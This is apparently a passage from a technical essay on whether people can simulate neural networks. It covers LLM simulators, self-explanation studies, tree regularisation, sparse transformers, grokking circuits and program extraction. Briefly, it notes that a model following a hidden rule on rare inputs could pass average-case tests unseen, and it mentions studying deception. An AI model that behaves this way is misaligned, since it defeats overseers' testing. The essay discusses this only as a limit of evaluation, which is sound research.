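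Researchers now usually have a language model, called the simulator, make the predictions. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4 with their human judges using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other (0.49 versus 0.50). On the choice between replies, it agreed with people slightly better than they agreed with each other (0.30 versus 0.27), although both figures are low.

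A language model used as a simulator is also good at the task itself, so if it can tell that a film review is negative, it may answer "negative" without considering what the target model would say. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns the simulator in its instructions that the target model makes mistakes and that predicting the correct answer will not work.

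*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) used language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, which sorted film reviews, news stories, short biographies and emotional messages into categories. A language model given only a description of the task and the names of the categories, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, still scored above 0.7 on several of the datasets.

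The researchers had balanced the test so that the classifier was right on half the texts and wrong on the other half, as Hase and Bansal had. If a is the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator matches, and b is the share of its errors that the simulator matches, then

score = (a + b) / 2

A simulator that always gives the correct label matches every correct output (a = 1) and none of the errors (b = 0), so it scores 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator must match at least 40% of the errors, even if it matches all the correct outputs. The simulator had no information about the classifier, so presumably both misclassify some of the same texts. For example, either could misclassify a review that praises the actors for three sentences before condemning the film.

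Explanations added little to this, though most of the gains were statistically significant. One of the four simulators showed the opposite pattern. The content of the explanations often made no difference. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as signs that somebody was not a dentist. The average score was 0.712 with either method.

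Poché and colleagues think that the simulators mostly solve the classification task directly and make little use of the explanations. Explanations helped most where the task was hard, such as telling anger from annoyance. Telling the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output, even when its own answer would differ, generally lowered the scores, so such an instruction may not be enough to stop simulators from solving the task directly.

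An earlier solution was to hide the category names, replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0", so that the simulator would have to learn from the examples and explanations instead of answering directly. To test this, Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that only reveals the hidden name: the concept behind Class_0 is "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons, yet it beat every real explanation method. Real explanations can reveal names too. Anyone who reads that Class_1 has to do with teeth will guess that it means dentists, and can then sort the biographies without thinking about the classifier.

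The simulators in these experiments were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason in writing before they answered. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task directly, so the problem might not shrink. The paper recommends testing more of the classifier's errors, using tasks that the simulator can't easily solve, and always comparing methods against an explanation that only leaks the label, since any real method should beat it.

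### What models' own explanations add

Several papers from 2026 test whether a language model's explanation of its own answer helps others predict the model, and these do include a control. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The simulator sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts how the model will answer the related question. It then predicts again with the explanation added. The simulator knows the original answer both times, so the explanation can't help merely by revealing it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs a two-phase test of this kind with human users as well as language models.

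*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, found that self-explanations do help. It tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The models judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to leave. Both cases in a pair came from the same dataset and, in most datasets, differed in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. Five other language models acted as simulators.

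Self-explanations raised the simulators' accuracy for every one of the 18 models, by between 4 and 11 percentage points. Because a simulator that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, the researchers also divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Going from 70% to 80% accuracy is a normalised gain of 0.10/0.30, or 33%, meaning the explanations removed a third of the errors. The models' normalised gains ranged from 11% to 37%. By subject, the gains ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

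Some explanations made predictions worse. Depending on the model, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that it follows the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. It chose the option that killed the men both times, so their sex appears to have mattered more than the stated principle. But hidden bias of this kind wasn't the usual cause of misleading explanations. When the task was to predict people's incomes, changes in education or occupation were more likely to make an explanation misleading than changes in sex or race.

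Language models can also give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is therefore poor evidence about whether an explanation is faithful. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this inconsistency by asking two of the models the same questions many times. Even a simulator that always knew the most likely answer would have had a normalised gain of only 78% for one model and 91% for the other. The actual gains were about 35% for both, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

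The control addresses the first problem Poché and colleagues identified, because a simulator that solves the task directly can do so with or without the explanation and gets no credit for it. But an explanation could still help by making the case for the answer clearer, without revealing anything about the model that gave it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations helped more in all five families, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

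The advantage was small, however. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 36% with their own explanations and 32% with those of outsiders. In the other four families, the difference was 3 percentage points or less. Explanations from a model with no access to the decision it was explaining gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of the gain is not evidence that a model can report on its own workings. The outsiders' explanations may still have been accurate, because models that learned from similar text probably weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways.

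The result also may not hold for less orderly tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) studies unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. Explanations by two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, did not help any of five simulators, the strongest of which was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Training the models to explain themselves didn't consistently make the explanations more helpful. The trained models' explanations were confident and specific about what would have changed their behaviour, but they were often wrong. The paper suggests that its results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A patient record has a dozen or so features that an explanation can mention, but almost anything in an open-ended prompt might have affected the answer. If that is right, self-explanations are least useful for unusual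 behaviour, which is the kind people most want explained.

### Good predictions without the algorithm

All of these experiments measure prediction on a sample of inputs. Mayne and colleagues point out that theirs is an average-case measure, which may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. Suppose a model behaves sensibly except on one input in a million, where it follows a hidden rule. A test with 7,000 randomly chosen inputs has less than a 1% chance of including such an input, so a person could predict the model perfectly throughout the test without knowing the rule exists.

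People can also predict ordinary cases very well without knowing how the model handles them. When a chess program loses its queen and can safely take the opponent's in return, almost any player can predict its next move without knowing whether it uses minimax, MCTS or a neural network. Similarly, the simulators that knew only the category names predicted the classifier's outputs by classifying the inputs themselves, and could not have described any step of its algorithm.

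## Can a network be trained so that people can follow it?

Most of the researchers in those experiments tried to explain a model that was already trained. Developers can also change the training to produce a network people can follow.

Many different sets of weights usually fit the same data about equally well. Regularisation is a way of telling the training procedure which ones to prefer. The developer adds a penalty to the error that training tries to minimise:

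total = sum of the losses on all training examples + λ × Ψ(W)

The loss on an example measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer. W stands for all the network's weights, Ψ(W) is the penalty, and λ sets its strength.

Developers normally use penalties to stop a network from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. An L2 penalty grows with the squares of the weights and an L1 penalty with their absolute sizes, so both favour small weights. Barnett suggested thinking of any penalty as a preference for some models over others, whatever its purpose. A developer who can measure how hard a network is to follow can use that measure as the penalty.

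Suppose two networks both have a loss of 100, but one has a penalty of 30 and the other a penalty of 8. If the penalty is multiplied by a λ of 2 and added to the loss, the totals are 160 and 116, so training favours the second network. It would still favour the second if that network's loss were 140, because its total would be 156. A developer who raises λ accepts giving up more accuracy for a simpler network.

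### Penalising networks that need long trees

Barnett's example was tree regularisation. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, adopted Lipton's criterion and looked for a way to train networks towards it. An arbitrary network's simulatability is difficult to measure, so they measured how long a decision tree has to be to imitate the network. The tree is a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates a complex one.

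For any set of weights, they calculate the penalty in four steps:

1. Run the network on a set of training inputs and record its yes-or-no outputs.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts those outputs from the inputs. The tree is supposed to imitate the network, so it should copy the network's mistakes too.
3. Prune the tree by removing branches that don't reduce its error on separate data.
4. Count the questions on each input's path through the tree and take the average.

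In symbols, with N inputs:

Ω(W) = (1/N) × the sum of pathlength(tree, xₙ) over all inputs xₙ

If 60% of patients reach a leaf after one question and the other 40% after three, the penalty is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8.

Wu and colleagues chose path length because a person simulating a tree works through only one path at a time. Counting every question in the tree could penalise an accurate tree that handles most cases quickly but needs a long branch for a few unusual ones.

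Ordinary training can't use this penalty. Networks learn by gradient descent, which works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the total, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves all the yes-or-no outputs unchanged, so the tree stays the same. When an output does flip, the tree may suddenly change shape. The penalty is therefore flat almost everywhere, with occasional jumps, and gives gradient descent no direction to follow.

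Wu and colleagues got around this by training a second, small network to estimate the penalty. Its input is the complete list of the first network's weights, and its output is a guess at the average path length. This guess changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use it. If Ω̂ is the estimate and ξ stands for the second network's own weights, training minimises

the sum of (Ω(Wⱼ) − Ω̂(Wⱼ, ξ))² over J examples + ε × ‖ξ‖²

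The last term is an ordinary L2 penalty on the second network. Each example is a set of weights with its true path length, which the researchers get by fitting the tree. They used 50 examples at a time for toy problems and 100 for real ones. Most came from the main network's recent weights, since older ones are a poor guide to its current behaviour. There were too few examples early in training, so the researchers added randomly chosen weights.

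The estimate only guides training. To show someone the tree, the researchers fit a real one to the finished network, so errors in the estimate can make the tree longer than necessary but not less faithful to the network.

### Results on speech, sepsis and HIV

The first test was a toy problem with 500 points in a square, where a parabola separated the positive points from the negative ones. The researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the points near the curve to encourage overfitting. The network had layers of 100, 100 and 10 units, far more than the problem needs. Strong L1 and L2 penalties turned its boundary into a straight line, which classified the points badly. Tree regularisation produced a boundary of horizontal and vertical steps, because each node in a decision tree compares one coordinate with a threshold. Among networks with path lengths below about five, the tree-regularised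 ones performed best.

The real-world tasks involved sequences. One was to identify stop consonants, such as "b" and "g", in recordings of 630 English speakers. The others were to predict outcomes for 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, using hourly vital signs and lab results, and for 53,236 people with HIV. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one step at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier steps.

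The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The table shows AUC for one outcome from each task, with the average path length in brackets. A network's path length is that of the tree that imitates it. The lengths for sepsis and HIV are summed over several outcomes, each with its own tree.

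| | Network without tree penalty | Network with moderate penalty | Network with strong penalty | Tree trained directly on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech: stop consonants | 0.962 (69) | 0.900 (28) | 0.708 (17) | 0.867 (59) |
| Sepsis: needs ventilation | 0.878 (94) | 0.834 (48) | 0.675 (26) | 0.851 (76) |
| HIV: death | 0.822 (67) | 0.817 (50) | 0.758 (24) | 0.760 (62) |

The penalty shortened the HIV network's path by a quarter with almost no loss in performance. On the sepsis task, a weaker penalty than those in the table cut the total path length from 94 to 61, with an AUC of 0.881, no worse than before. But a strong penalty worsened every network's performance, and the speech network lost a lot of accuracy before its tree was short. Wu and colleagues consider trees with path lengths up to 25 small enough to simulate by hand. At a path length of 25, the speech network's AUC had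 fallen from 0.962 to 0.863.

When the trees had to be short (path lengths of 20 to 30 on speech and 2 to 10 on sepsis), tree-regularised networks had an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than networks trained with L1 or L2 penalties. So if a hospital requires a network that a short tree can imitate, tree regularisation is the best of these penalties, but the requirement may still make the network's predictions less accurate.

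Filan cited the paper when he argued that regularising networks for transparency might reduce performance only a little. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the method seemed to work only for simple tasks, citing the speech task, where he read the AUC as about 0.95 for the network and 0.75 for the tree. The paper's table has 0.962 for the biggest network and 0.867 for the standalone tree, so the gap is about half as large as he thought. However, that tree needs 59 questions on average. Shah may have had a shorter tree in mind, and the network that the penalty had reduced to 23 questions scored only 0.747. His broader point still holds, because the task most like the ones people usually need neural networks for is also the one where short trees lose the most performance.

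Wu and colleagues also built hybrids, in which a GRU corrects the errors of a hidden Markov model, a simpler model that assigns each step of a sequence to one of a fixed number of states. One hybrid, with a path length of only ten, scored 0.929 on speech. But the tree covers only the GRU's corrections, so a person would still have to follow a hidden Markov model with 50 states. Such a model scores about 0.92 on its own.

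The tree penalty's loss of accuracy is a much more serious drawback than its extra training time, which averages less than 4% on the speech data and about 6% on sepsis. Barnett thought the method had a "rather crucial flaw" because it nearly doubled the training time. One pass through the speech data did take 3,977 seconds with the tree penalty and about 2,100 with an L2 penalty, and on sepsis the time rose from 822 to 2,015 seconds. But those times include training the second network, which the researchers did only once every 25 passes. Spreading that extra time over 25 passes gives an average of 2,191 seconds per pass for speech.

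### When the tree and the network disagree

A surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the model it imitates. Wu and colleagues summarise the fidelity of their trees as about 85–90%. For individual outcomes, it ranges from 81% for death in hospital from sepsis to 93% for three outcomes, including death from HIV.

At 85–90% fidelity, the tree's output differs from the network's for 100 to 150 of every 1,000 decisions, so the tree's path can't explain those decisions. A person who has only the tree can't tell which decisions these are, because every input gets an equally neat path. Someone who can also run the network can find the mismatches by comparing outputs, but still has no explanation for those decisions.

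The tree may not correctly explain the other 850 to 900 decisions either, because the network may have reached the same output as the tree for different reasons. High fidelity is also easy to reach if the network gives nearly every patient the same answer, since a "tree" that always gives that answer will usually agree with the network.

A doctor who treats sepsis looked at some of the trees for Wu and colleagues. He found the ventilation tree sensible, because its questions were about measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital was stranger, giving some young patients without organ failure a high risk of dying and others with organ failure a low one. The researchers report that this led to hypotheses about the effect of variables missing from the data. But fidelity was lowest for hospital deaths, at 81% for a smaller network trained on the same data. The strange rule might therefore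 have come from the network or from the tree's errors in imitating it, and running the network on such patients would show which.

A commenter on Barnett's post asked what people should do if something goes wrong and they discover that it was one of the 10–15% of cases. Barnett answered that he hoped for networks that are themselves more transparent, rather than ones that people interpret through a similar algorithm. He admitted that he had no good response on hand for the commenter's case and would need to think for much longer.

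Another commenter asked why anyone would use the network if the tree is interpretable. A third suggested that if the tree were accurate enough, people could use it instead and regard the method as a neat way to train decision trees. Barnett replied that he hoped somebody would design a penalty that kept a neural network's performance and also gave an understandable interpretation, which he conceded tree regularisation doesn't do.

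The two objections are connected. When two models disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Let d be the share of cases where the network and the tree disagree, and q the share of those disagreements in which the network is right. Then

network's accuracy − tree's accuracy = d × (2q − 1)

If the network and its tree disagree on 12% of patients, and the network is right about three-quarters of those and the tree about the rest, the network is 0.12 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 6 percentage points more accurate. All six points come from patients whose predictions the tree can't explain. Without this gain, a hospital may as well use the tree, so it would be keeping the network for those unexplained predictions.

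Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) partly accept this. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, they write that perfect fidelity would in some sense be undesirable, because they want the network to use its flexibility on examples that a simple tree would struggle with. So the unexplained cases should tend to be the hard ones, which are also the patients for whom a doctor is most likely to want a second opinion with reasons.

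### A readable tree beside an unreadable network

Barnett said that tree regularisation helps only with decision simulatability and, strictly speaking, doesn't achieve even that. A person with the tree gets a rough idea of why the network made a decision, but can't follow the network's own procedure.

The design of the penalty supports his view. The penalty depends on the average path length, not the size of the whole tree, so it favours trees that are quick to follow, even if nobody could learn the whole tree.

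The penalty also depends only on the network's outputs. Two networks that give the same answers on the reference inputs get the same tree and the same penalty, however different their calculations are, so the penalty doesn't make the calculations themselves easier to read. A person can memorise a small enough tree and run it on blank paper, but they have then learned the tree's algorithm, and the network may use a different one. The method is therefore of little use for finding what Barnett called bad cognitive policies. A tree could also leave out a rare harmful rule and still have high fidelity.

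Wu and colleagues later developed a regional version, for problems where no single short tree can imitate the network well. Experts divide the inputs into regions, such as patients with mild, moderate and severe organ failure, and each region gets its own tree. The penalty is the path length in the most complex region:

Ω = the largest of Ω₁, Ω₂, …, Ω_R

When the researchers penalised the sum of the path lengths instead, training sometimes reduced one region to a single answer for every patient, which kept the sum low but would be useless to those patients. Penalising only the region with the longest paths does not further simplify regions that are already simple. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) states that earlier penalties could not enforce simplicity in every region.

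In a toy problem with five regions, the regional penalty reached 93% accuracy with an average path of about eight questions, while a single-tree penalty reached 85% with about six. Wu and colleagues also showed nine regional trees to an intensive-care doctor, who found they matched the way he already grouped his patients. But fidelity on real data was between 88% and 91%, so roughly one decision in ten still had no valid explanation.

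### Forcing most of the weights to zero

To make the network's own algorithm readable, developers have to constrain its calculations as well as its outputs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Their attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and their other layers process each token separately.

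*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) was an earlier attempt. Its networks learn circuits that resemble programs in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do.

Gao and colleagues instead kept most of the transformer's design but removed nearly all its connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, until the sparsest models had about one in 1,000 left. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread one concept over many places, so training tends to put each concept in one place.

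The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. They switched off parts of the network by freezing them at their average values, and kept only the parts the task needed. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary "dense" model that was equally good at predicting code. When the researchers switched off only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the model was using it.

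The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals. One is positive at any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from there to the end of the text. The model then outputs the matching mark. A person could learn this in a few minutes and run it on blank paper, so this part of the network passes Barnett's test.

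Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. Understanding this let the researchers predict how it would fail. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give the same average as one in ten, so the circuit should treat a long nested list as a flat one. They tried long lists, and the model did leave out the second bracket. They also made it add an unnecessary bracket by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Both failures follow from the algorithm, but someone who had only watched the model handle short lists would have had no reason to expect them.

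The long-list trick also worked on dense models of similar ability. This is some evidence that the two kinds of model count brackets in the same way, although the researchers hadn't worked out the algorithm the dense models use.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to interpret by hand because they looked simple, and each still took about a day's work. The bracket circuit is also messier than their description of it, since its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network and the description omits further parts with another 1,217. The researchers are confident about how the quotation circuit works on their test examples, but some of its nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data. So a person who has learned one of these circuits knows how the model does one task but can't simulate the rest of the model.

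Sparse training also adds far more computation than tree regularisation does. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model bigger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They expect better methods to reduce the computation needed, but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so a leading commercial model is unlikely to be built this way.

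It might take less compute to train a sparse model as a readable counterpart to a dense one. Gao and colleagues connected the two with "bridges", which translate the activity of one into the activity of the other at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for double quotation marks to the one for single marks, then used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output a single mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect, and the researchers call the results preliminary. They suggest training such counterparts only on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, because covering everything a leading model does would take too much compute.

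More computing power may not be enough to train a network that people can follow. Gao and colleagues expect that complex behaviour in more capable models would produce huge circuits, which people might need automated tools to interpret. They also say that such models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, there would be no short algorithm to learn, however developers trained the network.

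*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It tests a sparse model from Gao and colleagues' work, along with other sparse and dense models, and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted one at a time in the sparse models but not in the dense ones. The paper also counts zeros as trivially interpretable, which inflates the overall share, because in a model where 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, 99.9% of the weights count as explained automatically. The result for the nonzero weights is more important, and it brings the sparse models closer to what Lipton called decomposability, where every part has an intuitive explanation. Someone who could explain every weight would still have to work out how millions of them combine before they could run the model's algorithm on blank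 paper.

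## Can a person learn a trained network's algorithm and run it

The quotation-mark circuit passes Barnett's test, but it is a small part of a network that Gao and colleagues had trained to be readable. Researchers have also worked out complete algorithms for a few tiny networks that nobody had tried to make readable. The clearest success is still *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which did this for a transformer that adds numbers.

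The network adds modulo 113. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. So 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. People do the same with 12 when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1.

The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest, so it had only memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The network couldn't have memorised answers it had never seen, so it must have learned some method.

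### Adding by turning dials

Imagine a dial whose pointer turns 1/113 of a circle with each step. A person can add 50 and 80 by turning the pointer 50 steps and then another 80. The pointer goes round once and stops at 17, so the person doesn't have to subtract 113. The network uses several such dials, and each step turns the pointer of dial k by k/113 of a circle.

The network records the position of a pointer as the cosine and sine of its angle. For each dial, it then does the following:

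1. Look up the cosine and sine of the angles for a and b, which are 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113.
2. Combine them to get the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b.
3. For every possible answer c from 0 to 112, calculate the cosine of the angle between a + b and c.

Step 2 uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Step 3 uses another identity of the same kind. Finally, the network adds up the results from all the dials:

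score(c) = the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over all the dials k

The answer with the highest score wins. (The real network gives some dials slightly more weight than others.)

For a = 50 and b = 80, the right answer is c = 17. Then a + b − c = 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1, the highest value a cosine can have.

With perfect arithmetic, one dial would be enough to give the right answer, but the margin is small. With k = 1, the correct answer, 17, scores 1, and 18 scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, so a tiny error could make the network choose the wrong answer. A faster dial doesn't help, because 113 is prime and every dial gives some wrong answer a score that close to 1. With k = 14, for example, 9 and 25 score about 0.998.

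The network that Nanda and colleagues examined uses five dials, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the scores with equal weights.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

Different wrong answers score well on different dials, so none scores well on all of them. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 33 and 1, score only about half as much as 17.

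Anyone who remembers some trigonometry could learn this algorithm in an afternoon. They would need to memorise five numbers and know how to work out a cosine by hand. Scoring all 113 answers takes 565 cosines, or more than nine hours at one a minute, but Barnett doesn't limit the time for the run. Like MCTS, the algorithm is tedious to carry out but easy to learn, so it passes his test.

### How the researchers checked

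The dials explain the network only if it actually uses them, so Nanda and colleagues looked for them in the weights. They found that the table of numbers representing the inputs contains only six notable frequencies, and that the later parts of the network use five of them. The weights that turn the neurons' activity into scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five dials. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the weights' size.

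They then measured the neurons' output along those ten patterns. The formulas for the cosine and sine of a + b accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in that output.

Finally, they deleted parts of the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network clearly worse, while keeping only those five cut its loss by 70%. When they kept only the neurons' activity outside the ten patterns, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers an equal chance (4.73).

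The network improves when it is changed to match the explanation more closely. This suggests that the trained network consists of the algorithm plus some noise, which the explanation leaves out. Of the 512 neurons, 433 fit a single frequency well, and the other 79 fit less well. A person working from the formula would therefore get the network's answers but not its exact numbers.

Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers follow changes during training that they couldn't have seen in the network's answers. They tracked the five frequencies and found that the network built the dials gradually, between about the 1,400th and 9,400th passes, while it was still failing on new pairs. The sudden improvement came later, when training removed what was left of the memorised answers.

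### The same function, a different algorithm

A much easier way to get the network's answers is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more. A ten-year-old can do this in seconds on blank paper, and will match a perfectly accurate network on every input without knowing what a cosine is.

People who already have their own method for a task can use it in the paper test instead of working out the model's. This is a serious problem because Barnett's definition requires that a person be able to operate the model's algorithm, and an examiner who checks only the final answers can't tell which algorithm the person used.

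The child knows the network's function, meaning which output goes with each input. The algorithm is the series of steps that produces the output, and many algorithms can compute the same function. A surrogate's fidelity measures only how well the surrogate matches the function.

An examiner could fix the test by asking for the intermediate results or what would happen if someone altered the network. A person who knows about the dials can predict that deleting frequency 14 will do damage and deleting frequency 15 won't, which they couldn't predict from ordinary addition alone.

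Networks differ from one another, as well as from children, in how they add. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used the method just described, which the researchers call the Clock. Others placed the numbers on circles in the same way but then used a different method, called the Pizza.

The Pizza takes the point halfway between a and b, which lies somewhere inside the circle. The line from the centre through this point depends only on a + b, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice of the circle the point is in. This needs absolute values, which the ordinary layers of a network can easily produce, whereas the Clock has to multiply numbers together. On one dial, the Pizza's score is

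score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The second part is the Clock's score. The extra part shrinks towards zero when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have the centre of the clock as their halfway point, although their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the extra part is only 0.027 for 0 and 29 on dial 1, compared with 1 for two equal numbers. The network compensates for this by using several dials.

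Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the two methods apart. When they removed all but one of a Pizza network's circles, it failed for particular differences between a and b, whereas a Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores on each of its three main circles, and the Clock formula for about 75%. So a person who had learned the Clock would predict the undamaged Pizza network's answers perfectly but be wrong about how it could fail.

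Which method a network learned depended largely on how much it could use attention. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future work. These percentages partly reflect the unusual mix of networks the researchers chose to train. Still, someone who knows one network's algorithm for a task can't assume that another network uses the same one.

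The number of algorithms also depends on how detailed the descriptions are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for networks that earlier papers had treated separately. At that level of abstraction, the Clock and the Pizza might count as one method. But a person needs the more detailed description to know what happens when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle.

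### Extracting programs automatically

Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis took a lot of manual effort. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to avoid this effort with MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a method for automatically turning networks into Python programs.

MIPS works on recurrent networks, the family that includes the GRUs in the tree regularisation experiments. It searches for the smallest network that can do the task perfectly, then simplifies that network's weights without changing its behaviour. It then examines the network's state, the numbers carried forward from one item in a list to the next. If these numbers always fall into a few tight clusters, the clusters may stand for combinations of ones and zeros, and if they fall on a grid, they may stand for whole numbers. Finally, MIPS searches for the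 shortest formulas that produce each new state from the last one and puts them in a program.

For example, a network that adds binary numbers has four clusters, which represent two bits, the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. MIPS extracted a program that adds in columns and carries, the method children learn at school. The researchers used proof-checking software to confirm that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones the network had never seen.

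MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks that a network had already learned perfectly. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, to write programs from a few example lists. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. Some of the tasks MIPS failed sound very easy. It could extract a program for keeping a running total modulo 3, but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. It also failed when the network carried a continuously varying quantity forward, as the network seemed to do when finding the most common number in a list.

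A correct program can also be unreadable. One network's task was to add up the last five numbers in a list. Without the step that simplifies the weights, MIPS produced a program with five variables that start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and affect each other in ways no programmer would choose. With that step, it produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them up. Both programs are correct, and a patient person could memorise either and run it on paper, but they would understand what they were doing only with the second.

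The readable program is a better-justified description of the network than a surrogate tree, because MIPS builds it from the network's internal states instead of fitting it to the outputs. But the program describes a transformed version of the network. The original network stores the last five numbers as scrambled combinations, so whether "remember five numbers and add them" is its algorithm again depends on how much detail the description should include.

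### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) suggest testing a person's claim to know a network's algorithm by asking them to prove how accurate the network is. Anyone can do this without understanding the network by running it on every possible input, but a person who knows how it works should be able to skip most of the inputs, so their proof should be shorter.

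The researchers tried this on 151 tiny transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has about 8,300 weights, and their algorithm fits in one sentence: give larger numbers much more attention, then copy the number that gets the most. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller in the same list. Even when the numbers are 63, 62, 62 and 62, the 63 gets 53% of the attention and the three 62s share the rest.

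There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The table shows how much arithmetic each of three kinds of proof needs and the accuracy it guarantees, averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Split the network into parts and check each part | about 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use the whole account of how it works | about 2^21 | 70.2% |

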